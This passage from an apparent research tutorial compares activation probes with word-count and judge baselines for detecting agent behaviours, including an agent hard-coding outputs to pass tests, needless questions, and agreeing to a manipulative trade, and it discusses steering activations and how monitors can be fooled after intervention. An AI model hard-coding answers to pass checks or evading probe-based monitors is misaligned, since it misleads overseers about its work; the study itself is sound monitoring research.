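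Similarly, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed in 2019 that a partial-input baseline can miss a shortcut in a dataset. In one common language task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only the second sentence. If it does well, the dataset contains a shortcut. Researchers had also taken a low score as a sign that the dataset had no shortcut. Feng and colleagues built datasets with a trivial shortcut that involved both sentences, so any classifier given only one was bound to fail.

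Word counts similarly miss some information in the text. In the prime-number task, the number 11 appears in both the test and the agent's hard-coded answer. A simple rule could catch this by comparing the test's expected values with the numbers the code returns. Word counts would miss the match because they don't record where a number occurs, so a probe that detected it would appear to have found something beyond the text.

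The researcher can narrow down what the gap means by adding stronger baselines, such as a fine-tuned text classifier or a language-model judge given the same text. Another useful comparison is a probe on a different model's activations, which Jalal-Kamali used to estimate how much of a result came from the prompt. If the agent's own activations predict its behaviour much better than any of these, it is more plausible that they reveal something about its decision. A probe that only matches a large text classifier may still be useful, because it takes very little extra compute to run alongside the agent.

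### Equal scores can hide different evidence

Two detectors can have the same score and succeed on different runs. If a word-count baseline and a probe both have an AUROC of 0.90 against correct labels, the equal scores don't show that the probe uses the same words.

For example, suppose the activation probe and the word-count classifier each flag 160 of the 200 hard-coded runs and none of the 800 honest ones. Each then has an AUROC of (0.80 + 1.00)/2 = 0.90. The two sets of 160 could be identical, or they could share only 120 runs, so that each detector finds all 40 runs the other misses. In the second case, flagging a run when either detector does would catch all 200 and raise the AUROC to 1.0. The researcher should therefore also fit a classifier that uses both the word counts and the activations. If it does clearly better than the word counts alone, the activations add something this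 baseline couldn't provide.

Another way is to test the probe and the text-only method on runs where they should disagree. The misleading queries served this purpose, since the two methods performed much more similarly on ordinary ones. Jeong and colleagues similarly tested their probes on passages that contained words typical of a different operation. The probes still had an AUROC of 0.92 for one model and 0.88 for another. A probe that had learned only each operation's typical words should have done much worse. For hard-coding, the researcher could use runs in which the agent mentions hard-coding but then writes an honest solution, together with runs in which it hard-codes the outputs without saying so.

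For needless questions, the baseline of 0.93 to 0.99 shows that the probe didn't need anything beyond the visible prompt, but the direction it found could still be more than a record of the prompt's words. Zavattari and colleagues changed the activations to test this.

### Changing the activations

A word-count classifier offers nothing comparable, because its coefficients aren't part of the model. A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations, and the researcher can move the activations along that direction while the model runs. If *u* is the direction as a vector of length 1 and *h* the activation, then

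$$h' = h + (c - u\cdot h)\,u$$

changes the value along *u* to *c* and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Zavattari and colleagues chose *c* in two ways. If the value along *u* averages 2 when the model asks a question and −1 when it acts, the smaller change sets it to −1. The larger one goes past that by the distance between the averages, to −4.

The larger change turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, 95% of the changed replies also acted on the right item. So the direction can influence the decision, which a high AUROC alone could never have shown. The smaller change did much less, and another direction sometimes did more. This "style" direction came from comparing prompts that told the model always to ask with prompts that told it never to:

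| Needless questions turned into actions | Qwen2.5-3B | gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's direction, larger change | 97% | 83% |
| Probe's direction, smaller change | 15 of 74 | 9 of 76 |
| Style direction, smaller change | 5 of 74 | 76 of 76 |
| Random direction, smaller change | 0 of 74 | 0 of 76 |

On gemma, the direction that predicted the questions almost perfectly was poor at preventing them at the smaller setting. The random direction is also a weak control. Its average value is nearly the same for questions and actions, so the procedure hardly moves the activation, and the larger change had no random control. It is important to compare against random pushes as large as the real ones, because Margolin found that these could shift the estimated probability of going along by up to 20 points.

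Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, their study of how models assign blame. They compared each push along a probe's direction with a push of the same size in a random direction, and with another along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Shuffled labels are more useful here than in scoring because they show what the procedure does when the direction has no meaning. A direction learned from regex labels would still beat this control if pushing along it changed how often the agent wrote the matched words.

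A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use in its decision. Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous, and it worked almost perfectly. On the two models where they tested it fully, changing the activations to indicate a clear request removed at most one question in 74. The models apparently represented the request as clear and asked anyway. They may have used this information in some way that a single direction doesn't capture, but the probe's score evidently didn't measure whether they used it.

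Conversely, a probe can stop working once someone acts on it. Margolin artificially put the agent into four emotional states, in which it agreed to a manipulative trade at least 92% of the time. The probe flagged all four. A push towards refusal then lowered the probe's score so far that it flagged none of them, but in two of the states the agent still made the trade in 94% and 96% of cases. A researcher who relied on the probe to check the intervention would have wrongly judged it a success.

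Regex labels can mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the hard-coding regex, pushes the agent's activations along the probe's direction, and sees the share of matched runs rise from 15% to 40%. The direction clearly influences what the agent writes, but the match rate would rise just as much if the agent only talked about hard-coding more often. To check whether the code changed too, the researcher has to run the hidden tests on it. If the agent's functions still return 541 for the 100th prime as often as before, the push has probably changed only how often the agent mentions hard-coding.
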